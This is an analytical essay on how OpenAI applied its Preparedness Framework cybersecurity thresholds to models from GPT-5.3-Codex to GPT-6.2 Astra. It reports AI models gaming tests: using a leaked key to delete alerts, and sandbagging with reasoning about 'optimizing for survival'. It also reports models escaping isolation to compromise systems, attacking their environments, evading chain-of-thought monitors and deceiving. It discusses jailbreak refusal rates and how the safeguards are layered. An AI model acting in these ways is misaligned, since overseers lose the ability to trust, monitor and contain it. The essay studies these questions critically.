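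About a month later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. It called the decision precautionary and acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in a public post that he believed releasing the model without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). For GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI again wrote that it lacked definitive evidence and was taking precautions. Altman was more definite that day, writing on X that the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

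The precedent suggests that OpenAI's warnings deserve attention. Both times OpenAI predicted that its models would cross a threshold, a designation followed within three months, probably because the company could already see how its next models were doing. But the two correct forecasts are weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because OpenAI also makes the designations, and it can make one whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

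The two warnings differ most in how much misuse OpenAI would accept. Heidecke said stopping 99% of harmful biological requests wouldn't be enough and the company needed "near perfection". As a precaution, OpenAI chose to withhold detailed laboratory help from the general public. In the cybersecurity post, OpenAI wrote that no system could completely prevent misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses", and that it wanted its models to be as helpful as possible to legitimate defenders.

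The difference makes sense because most people never need help with a dangerous virus, but thousands of companies need someone to look for flaws in their software every day, and refusing them would leave those flaws unfixed. A single successful biological attack could also kill a great many people, while most computer break-ins do limited damage. However, OpenAI noted that a would-be bioweapons maker still needs a laboratory and controlled materials, whereas someone with a working exploit needs little more than a computer and a connection to the target.

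## On what evidence was a model first treated as High?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity because it had passed all three of the company's tests. A failed test could have justified a lower rating, but the tests couldn't prove that the model was High. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

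### From three passes to one rating

OpenAI calls the indicative score for each test a canary threshold. Passing all three was necessary for High but not sufficient. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could not rule out High from its test results.

OpenAI chose to treat the model as High, though the test results didn't require this. The Safety Advisory Group could have asked for a deeper study, and OpenAI could have withheld the model until that study was finished.

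Altman's statement that the model "hits 'high'" was less careful because it describes a finding about the model, while the system card supports only a decision about how to handle it. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported his statement alongside the caveat about definitive evidence. SecurityBrief Asia instead wrote that OpenAI "classifies" the model as High.

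### The scores

| Test | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag, professional | Below GPT-5.2-Codex | Highest of 2025 | Level with GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench | Slightly below GPT-5.2-Codex | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, all 15 scenarios | 9 (60%) | 8 (53%) | 12 (80%) |
| Cyber Range, the 11 older scenarios | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Cyber Range, the 4 new scenarios | 0 | 0 | 2 |

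GPT-5.3-Codex improved most on Cyber Range, the set of emulated networks. But four new scenarios widened its lead, because both older Codex models failed all of them. On the eleven older scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed only one more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

GPT-5.3-Codex solved three scenarios that no earlier model had solved. In one, the model had to notice that an internal web server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out how the compiled code behaved, and break into the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without that help.

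In another scenario, the model had to control a machine over unreliable connections, which took a lot of guessing and waiting. The third scenario depended on a vulnerability from 2025. OpenAI had originally planned to give the model a web browser, but GPT-5.3-Codex found the flaw without one by probing the service. These results are closer to the definition of High than a solved puzzle is, because the model had to work out what to attack as well as how.

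GPT-5.3-Codex also found weaknesses that OpenAI had left in the test by accident. In a scenario about avoiding detection, it set off so many alerts that the test stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used the key to enter the system that collected the alerts, deleted them and captured the flag. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model tried similar tricks and failed, so the table lists the scenario as a failure. Real companies also leave keys in logs, so the failure may understate what the model could do to one of them.

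The system card is inconsistent about which earlier model solved Leaked Token, a scenario that GPT-5.3-Codex failed. The table lists GPT-5.2-Codex, but the text lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The table is probably right, because solving Leaked Token would have been GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's tenth pass and raised its score to 67%, and OpenAI reported 60%. OpenAI had also removed an unintended way to solve the scenario, discovered during GPT-5.2-Codex's release, so GPT-5.3-Codex may have faced a harder version than its predecessor did.

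### Which test tipped the decision

The change to High formally depended on CVE-Bench, a benchmark of flaws in web applications. In December, OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, and CVE-Bench was the test of consistency. The capture-the-flag result hadn't changed, and OpenAI hadn't given Cyber Range as the reason for the December rating. If OpenAI used the same CVE-Bench threshold for both models, that threshold was above 87% and no higher than 90%.

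Three percentage points is a very small difference on which to change a rating. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts. If a model had an 88% chance of success on every attempt, its score would typically fall between about 82% and 94% by chance. If OpenAI had rerun the benchmark, the two models could have come out in the opposite order.

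The Cyber Range results are better evidence that the model had become more capable, and OpenAI relied on them heavily when it explained the rating. It called them "a clear step up from prior models" and said the range of successes was consistent with High. If the model had scored 86% on CVE-Bench, OpenAI's rule would have put it below High despite those successes.

### Evidence that the model fell short

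Irregular, the outside security company, found much less progress. It reran its challenges on the two GPT-5.2 models for comparison:

| Irregular's challenges, average success | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Vulnerability discovery and exploitation | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evasion | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex clearly outscored GPT-5.2-Codex only on network attacks, where the general-purpose GPT-5.2 scored higher than both. GPT-5.3-Codex had the lowest score of the three on vulnerability discovery and exploitation, which is one of the two ways a model can qualify as High.

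It also failed to complete any scenario in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multistage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that the model often found a plausible way in, but then lost track of the plan or couldn't adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. Irregular judged the model "materially similar" to its two predecessors, and described High as a "conservative deployment posture" that canary thresholds can trigger.

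Some of the differences between GPT-5.3-Codex and the older models may come from the software Irregular used to run them. It ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's command-line tool and the older models in its own software. GPT-5.3-Codex also sometimes gave up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions, and Irregular had to tell it to continue. Still, it is hard to describe a model as automating complete operations if it can't finish a multi-stage attack in a realistic test.

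Irregular's findings are less clear about whether the model removed bottlenecks. Irregular thought GPT-5.3-Codex could ease them, especially in vulnerability research with well-defined tasks, and that moderately skilled attackers would benefit most. This is close to version 2's overall condition for High, but Irregular was describing help for a person, and both routes to High that OpenAI names involve automation.

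Some of the evidence for the High rating came from real software. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation used the model to find previously unknown bugs in open- and closed-source programs. Those bugs weren't part of a prepared exercise, so they are stronger evidence that the model can find vulnerabilities than a capture-the-flag score. But OpenAI didn't report how serious the bugs were or whether the model had exploited them, and the definition of High requires exploitation as well as discovery.

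On this evidence, the model may have been High, but it probably couldn't yet carry out a complete attack on a reasonably hardened company by itself. The case for High was stronger under the vulnerability criterion, but even there OpenAI had little evidence that the model could exploit flaws in well-maintained software.

### Is "cannot rule out" a good standard?

The main argument for the standard is that failing to recognize a High model is much worse than treating a model as High when it isn't. Unneeded safeguards mean that security engineers face unnecessary refusals and identity checks, but if OpenAI releases a High model without safeguards, it can't undo whatever attackers achieve before it notices.

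Tests can also miss a model's abilities. Apollo Research reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. Apollo didn't report the same behavior on hacking tests, but its finding is still a good reason not to wait for proof that a model is dangerous.

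The argument against the standard is that it leaves the definition of High unused, because OpenAI did not claim that GPT-5.3-Codex removed any bottlenecks. OpenAI also did not explain what definitive evidence would look like. "Cannot rule out" could describe a model with a 10% or a 90% chance of being High, and the difference matters to a company deciding how much to spend on its defenses.

The uncertainty can also carry over from one model to the next. In March, OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose reasoning model, as High because its results closely matched those of GPT-5.3-Codex, which nobody had shown to be High. GPT-5.4 Thinking had also passed the canary thresholds, so its rating didn't depend on the comparison alone. In May, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model built for quick answers, as High because it closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking.

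A precautionary rating can be temporary, as OpenAI's experience in biology shows. In August 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology, also without definitive evidence. Researchers later ran a randomized trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a physical laboratory. Among those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. In March 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 "in fact did not reach High capability in biology".

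The trial did not rule out a substantial benefit. Its pooled estimate was that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Though inconclusive, it measured something close to what the biology threshold describes. A cybersecurity version could give a model to some teams of moderately skilled attackers and only ordinary tools to others, then count how many well-maintained practice networks each group broke into. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published such a trial for any model it has treated as High in cybersecurity.

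The standard is therefore a sensible way to decide when to add safeguards, but the public learns little from it about what a model can do. OpenAI could keep the precautionary rule and also publish its estimate of how likely the model is to meet the definition of High.

### The safeguards

OpenAI designed the safeguards around "frontier-level cyber operations", meaning long, coordinated campaigns for purposes such as espionage, coercion or large-scale theft. It distinguished these from "conventional cyber abuse", such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. This distinction is in tension with version 2's concern about the volume of familiar attacks. Under OpenAI's threat model, the attacks of model D, the imaginary agent that holds ordinary companies to ransom, might count as conventional abuse, although model D is clearly High. In practice the safeguards would still apply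 to model D, because they also cover malware and stolen passwords.

There were four main layers:

- **Refusal training.** OpenAI trained the model to help with ordinary security work and to refuse harmful actions, such as writing malware to use on someone else's systems. For riskier work with legitimate uses, such as automated vulnerability research on hardened systems, the model was to give as much help as it could without the most sensitive details.
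- **Two-stage monitoring.** A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model judged how dangerous they were. OpenAI could then route risky traffic to a less capable model.
- **Account enforcement.** OpenAI tracked each account's behavior over time and could warn users, restrict their access or ban them. Human experts reviewed some of the most serious cases.
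- **Trusted Access for Cyber.** People who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity to keep them. Members could use the model for work such as penetration testing, malware analysis and cryptographic research, but OpenAI could still remove them for seeking harmful help.

Testers found gaps in these protections before the release, although OpenAI judged them sufficient overall.

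The monitoring also produced many false alarms, because OpenAI had set it to catch as much dangerous activity as possible. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24% of the model responses flagged by the second stage were risky enough to justify the flag. The figure would be different for everyday traffic, but false alarms like these show why defenders needed a way to keep their access.

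Anyone who logged in with a suitable account had the High-level capabilities by default, although Goldman described the most sensitive uses as "gated" behind the new program. OpenAI asked for identity checks only after frequent risky use, so an attacker could start without verification, though their use would be monitored. OpenAI delayed full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale.

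With GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI stopped switching suspicious users to a weaker model and began blocking individual messages for some customers, including those outside Trusted Access whose data it did not keep. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the April expansion of Trusted Access as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

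OpenAI then tightened the restrictions on everyone else. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that the new safeguards could also interfere with harmless work, and let users retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

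Some press reports name GPT-5.6 Sol as the first High model, but OpenAI's system cards show that it came five months after GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Model | 2026 card | Cybersecurity designation | How OpenAI described the evidence | Cyber Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | Treated as High | Cannot be certain, cannot rule it out | 12 of 15 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March | Treated as High | Same wording | 11 of 15 |
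| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 March | Below High | "Determined" from its evaluations | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | Treated as High, below Critical | A new test is "important evidence" of High capability | 14 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May | Treated as High | Closely matches GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10 of 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | Treated as High, below Critical | The same test is "important evidence" of High capability | Not given |
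| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | 9 July | Treated as High, below Critical | They "do reach our High threshold" | Not given |

OpenAI didn't give every new model the label. OpenAI found that Codex-Spark, a very fast coding model, had no plausible chance of reaching High.

The designation hardly changed, since OpenAI was still "treating" its models as High in July, but the company became more confident about the evidence. Its firmest statement was that Terra and Luna, the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, had reached the threshold. OpenAI considered Sol more capable in cybersecurity than either, so Sol must have reached it too.

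The change began with GPT-5.5 and a test called VulnLMP, in which a model spends days looking for flaws in widely used software, including web browsers. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 found credible flaws in hardened programs and sometimes gained partial control over how a program behaved. It did not produce a complete working exploit, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for rating it below Critical.

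Outside testers also found that GPT-5.5 could do much more than GPT-5.3-Codex, the first High model. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the 11 CyScenarioBench challenges, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. Irregular wrote that GPT-5.5 might remove some bottlenecks by automating the discovery and exploitation of relevant vulnerabilities, which is almost the wording of version 2 of the framework. The UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex had failed to complete the attack, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours.

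By July, there was direct evidence for the vulnerability route. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on current commercial software and devices, and the model solved 19 of 197 challenges. One flaw it found let users with read-only access change or delete data in a widely used database system. GPT-5.5 had solved 11 of 205 challenges, but it had already found the most severe of the zero-days.

Those success rates are low, but an attacker may need only one working flaw. GPT-5.5 is therefore probably the first model with good public evidence that it met the definition of High, although most of the evidence about its zero-days came out after its release. It is still unclear whether GPT-5.3-Codex met the definition.

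The evidence for the other route, complete operations, was weaker even in July. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts, and the UK institute concluded that the model could attack small companies with weak security once it was inside their networks. A "reasonably hardened" company should be harder to attack than those companies.

By then OpenAI had also stopped listing Cyber Range among its tests for High and had replaced the capture-the-flag set with 63 challenges, which it chose partly because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them. All three GPT-5.6 models passed the High threshold on the new set. GPT-5.3-Codex might well fail it, but OpenAI published neither the threshold nor a new rating for that model.

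In August, OpenAI was still "treating" updated versions of Sol and Luna as High. That month it also applied the "cannot rule out" standard to the next level, Critical, and concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached it.

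## What did the framework require at Critical, and what happened when a model got there?

Under version 2, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical standard". When Astra approached that level in August 2026, OpenAI paused part of the work and continued the rest under tighter controls. It released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but it didn't, and it appears not to have published a successor to version 2 by early December.

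### The two definitions

Both versions have two routes to Critical, one for exploits and one for complete attacks.

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | Working zero-days of all severity levels "across all software projects", without human intervention | The same, but in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Complete attacks | Novel strategies, devised and carried out against hardened targets from a high-level goal | Almost unchanged |
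| Further development | Allowed only if mitigations bring the risk down to High | Halted until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for Critical |
| Release | Post-mitigation score of Medium or below | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as at High |

If "all" is taken literally, no model could have met the beta's exploit criterion, because some programs are so small that they have no flaw to exploit. Even if "all" meant "nearly all", a model that could break every browser but only half of the world's operating systems would not have met it.

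Version 2's wording is easier to meet than the beta's. A model that could exploit all software could also exploit many hardened critical systems, but a model that could exploit many of those systems might not be able to exploit all software. If testers tried a model on 200 well-protected programs that hospitals, banks and phone networks depend on, and it produced working exploits for 60, it would clearly meet version 2's condition but fall far short of the beta's. If it produced only five, raters could disagree about whether it met version 2's condition, because OpenAI doesn't say how many is "many".

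OpenAI doesn't define "critical systems" either. The phrase could mean only things like power grids or also include a browser that a billion people use. OpenAI's rationale for the threshold doesn't settle this, since it still refers to exploits "for all software", apparently a leftover from the beta. The danger it describes is that one person or small group could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. That would take exploits for the right few systems, not for all software, so the lower threshold fits the rationale better than the old one did.

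### What the halt covers

The beta's rule applied to forecasts as well as to finished models. In OpenAI's worked example, a projection that a model would be Critical in cybersecurity within six months was enough to stop training. Work that made the model safer could continue. OpenAI also needed dependable evidence that a Critical model would not start Critical-level tasks on its own initiative.

Version 2's instruction to "halt further development" is weaker than it sounds, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, which it could do by writing them down. A separate rule partly compensates by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Together, the two rules require OpenAI to set a standard and then meet it before continuing.

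In April 2025 no such standard existed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on LessWrong, said that OpenAI hadn't yet figured out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI more or less conceded this in version 2, writing that it had no Critical models and that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". OpenAI did not commit to an update, but the halt was plainly a placeholder for rules it meant to write later.

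### August 2026

On 9 July, OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical because the model could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, the same standard of proof it had used for its first High model. OpenAI said the evidence included tests from "the past few days", so the company had far less than the six months' notice in the beta framework's example.

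OpenAI announced the finding the next day. It said it was pausing internal activity with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also said it now monitored every use of Astra as an agent. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

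OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an earlier incident, in July, when the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Astra was not involved.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs were paused until they met the new security requirements. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety, and noted that the framework had committed the company to pausing at Critical.

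The dates suggest that the framework didn't cause the two-week pause. On 18 August, OpenAI described the pause as already over, so it must have begun by about 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its infrastructure. Early test results for Astra may have influenced the decision, but the pause is weaker evidence that the Critical threshold worked than the coverage implied. The restrictions announced on 7 August are better evidence, because OpenAI directly linked them to its conclusion about Astra.

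On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run, apparently the one it had been holding back, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The larger runs it had delayed were for future versions of Astra, so that part of the slowdown probably delayed those versions more than Astra itself.

### The evidence for Critical

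OpenAI was much more definite about Astra than it had been about its first High model. It wrote that Astra "meets" the threshold, and had results from real software as well as benchmarks.

Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because Astra could have learned about those flaws in training, so it built a second test set from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

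The most direct evidence came from assessments in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools. The experts could supervise but weren't allowed to contribute ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system, and it produced working exploits for both. The work on the operating system took less than 12 hours, and the work on the browser took 29. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that version, which took another 12 hours.

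Irregular also found a large improvement:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's challenges on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's multi-stage attacks, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| OpenAI's test on the kinds of software that help contain its models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. The Critical definition requires success against hardened systems, so these results seem to conflict with OpenAI's finding. Both can be right if Irregular's "fully hardened" is stricter than "hardened", which OpenAI left undefined.

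The word "many" is also open to dispute. OpenAI described two targets from its expert assessments, a browser and an operating system, and Irregular added phones and cloud databases. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the threshold leaves out the word "critical". I think the designation was still reasonable, since Astra had broken several kinds of software that almost everyone relies on, and whether it broke more would mostly have depended on how long the testers kept going.

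Under the beta's wording, this evidence would not have shown that Astra met the exploit condition, because a model that fails 140 of 226 challenges is far from able to exploit all software. OpenAI would have had to show that Astra met the other condition by planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets, but it had published less about that. The multi-stage results gave some support, but Astra's average success rate on them was 59%, and the tests were prepared exercises.

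Three months later, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, provided better evidence. The tests used a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review. Unlike the makers of a capture-the-flag exercise, the institute had not planted a way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed them all. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show Astra's capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it. They support OpenAI's ratings of Critical for Astra and High for Sol.

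### Did OpenAI do what the text required?

Training and evaluation that met the new security requirements continued throughout August, so OpenAI did not halt all further development. Axios described the slowdown as required by the framework, but the framework's word is "halt", and OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

Even though OpenAI only suspected in August that Astra was Critical, it would have a poor case for saying the duty hadn't yet begun. Version 2 calls for additional safeguards during development even for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, and OpenAI had spent six months treating models as High on the same kind of suspicion. If the duty began only with the formal designation, OpenAI's conduct looks even odder, because it restarted its large training run four days before designating Astra and announced no new halt afterwards.

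A better defense is that the halt was supposed to end once OpenAI had specified its safeguards, and OpenAI listed stricter controls on the day it announced the finding. But that list may not amount to a standard. On 18 August OpenAI was still describing requirements it had "defined and started implementing" over the preceding weeks, and much of its research had yet to move to the new environments. Some work on Astra therefore probably went ahead before the standard was complete.

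Applying the halt in version 2 literally would also have stopped some of the research OpenAI needed to make Astra safe, because nobody can test a model's alignment or safeguards without running it. The beta had an exception for safety and alignment work, but the halt in version 2 doesn't. OpenAI moved this work to the secure environments first.

OpenAI described many individual safeguards in unusual detail, including encrypted copies of the model, an alignment test that a model must pass before wider internal use, and monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it checks. It also set two goals for a Critical model: attackers must not be able to use it against hardened systems, and OpenAI must be able to detect and contain the model's own unauthorized actions quickly. But it has not said publicly how good each safeguard has to be. Version 2 has an appendix on the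 controls that meet the High standard, and there is no public equivalent for Critical.

OpenAI did not update the framework before designating Astra. It announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the document, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra using version 2's definitions and linked the announcement to the framework's April 2025 page. No rule required OpenAI to update the framework first, but it was expected to. The update was supposed to settle what Critical required before the release of a commercially valuable model depended on the answer. Instead, OpenAI made those decisions in the few weeks before a launch.

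The delays were real, and OpenAI says they came at "great cost". It presents the episode as proof that it will slow down when its protections aren't good enough, but it decided for itself which work counted as safe to continue, when the standard was good enough and when the pause could end.

### The release

Version 2 sets the same standard for releasing a Critical model as for releasing a High one. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, although OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that introduces a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Under the beta, safeguards would have had to lower Astra's score two levels, from Critical to Medium.

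After a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. For other users, OpenAI relied mainly on refusals, automated monitoring and tighter limits on suspicious accounts.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made twelve would have about a 66% chance of at least one success. The other safeguards would have to stop that attacker, and OpenAI did not publish how often the whole system fails.

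The safeguards against the model's own misbehavior rely on alignment and monitoring. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings.

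The monitoring result was worse. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there, and when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI pointed out that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke fewer rules overall. But OpenAI had described monitoring as a second layer of defense in case alignment failed, and monitoring had become less dependable with Astra, the first model for which the framework required it at Critical.

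### Later models and the missing update

OpenAI's firmest decision came after Astra, when it abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had done badly on alignment tests, proving more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions.

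In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection applies at least as much to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reportedly dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior rather than its capability level. Version 2 of the framework sets no pass mark for alignment, so OpenAI could have used it to defend either releasing the model or dropping it.

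The Critical rating soon became routine. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security work that it rated Critical, to approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) relays OpenAI's report that the model developed working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same set-up. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity.

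GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November, and OpenAI designated both Critical in cybersecurity (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). Before September, OpenAI had not rated any model Critical in cybersecurity. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that it rated High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the tests used to assess Critical cybersecurity capability.

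Some protections got weaker between the two generations. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI acknowledging that resistance to jailbreaks had slipped. OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse in response. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI "does not seem to have any plan to fix this" and that such monitoring would soon be little use where it mattered most. He accepted that, for now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. He had also judged GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned", whereas OpenAI called it its most aligned model to date.

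OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the revision of the Preparedness Framework that it announced in August. Its *Safety* news page lists a revised Model Spec, several system cards and a new tool for stopping AI workloads between early October and 9 November, but no new Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from May, so it can't be the announced revision.

The closest thing to a replacement is OpenAI's 18 November post on its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarizes two of the post's rules for research. OpenAI trains these models without an internet connection and training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The company can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These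 rules are more exact than anything in version 2, but the post describes OpenAI's practices and doesn't redefine High or Critical. OpenAI has now released at least four models that it rates Critical, and its published rule for that level is still the April 2025 instruction to halt until it has specified a standard.
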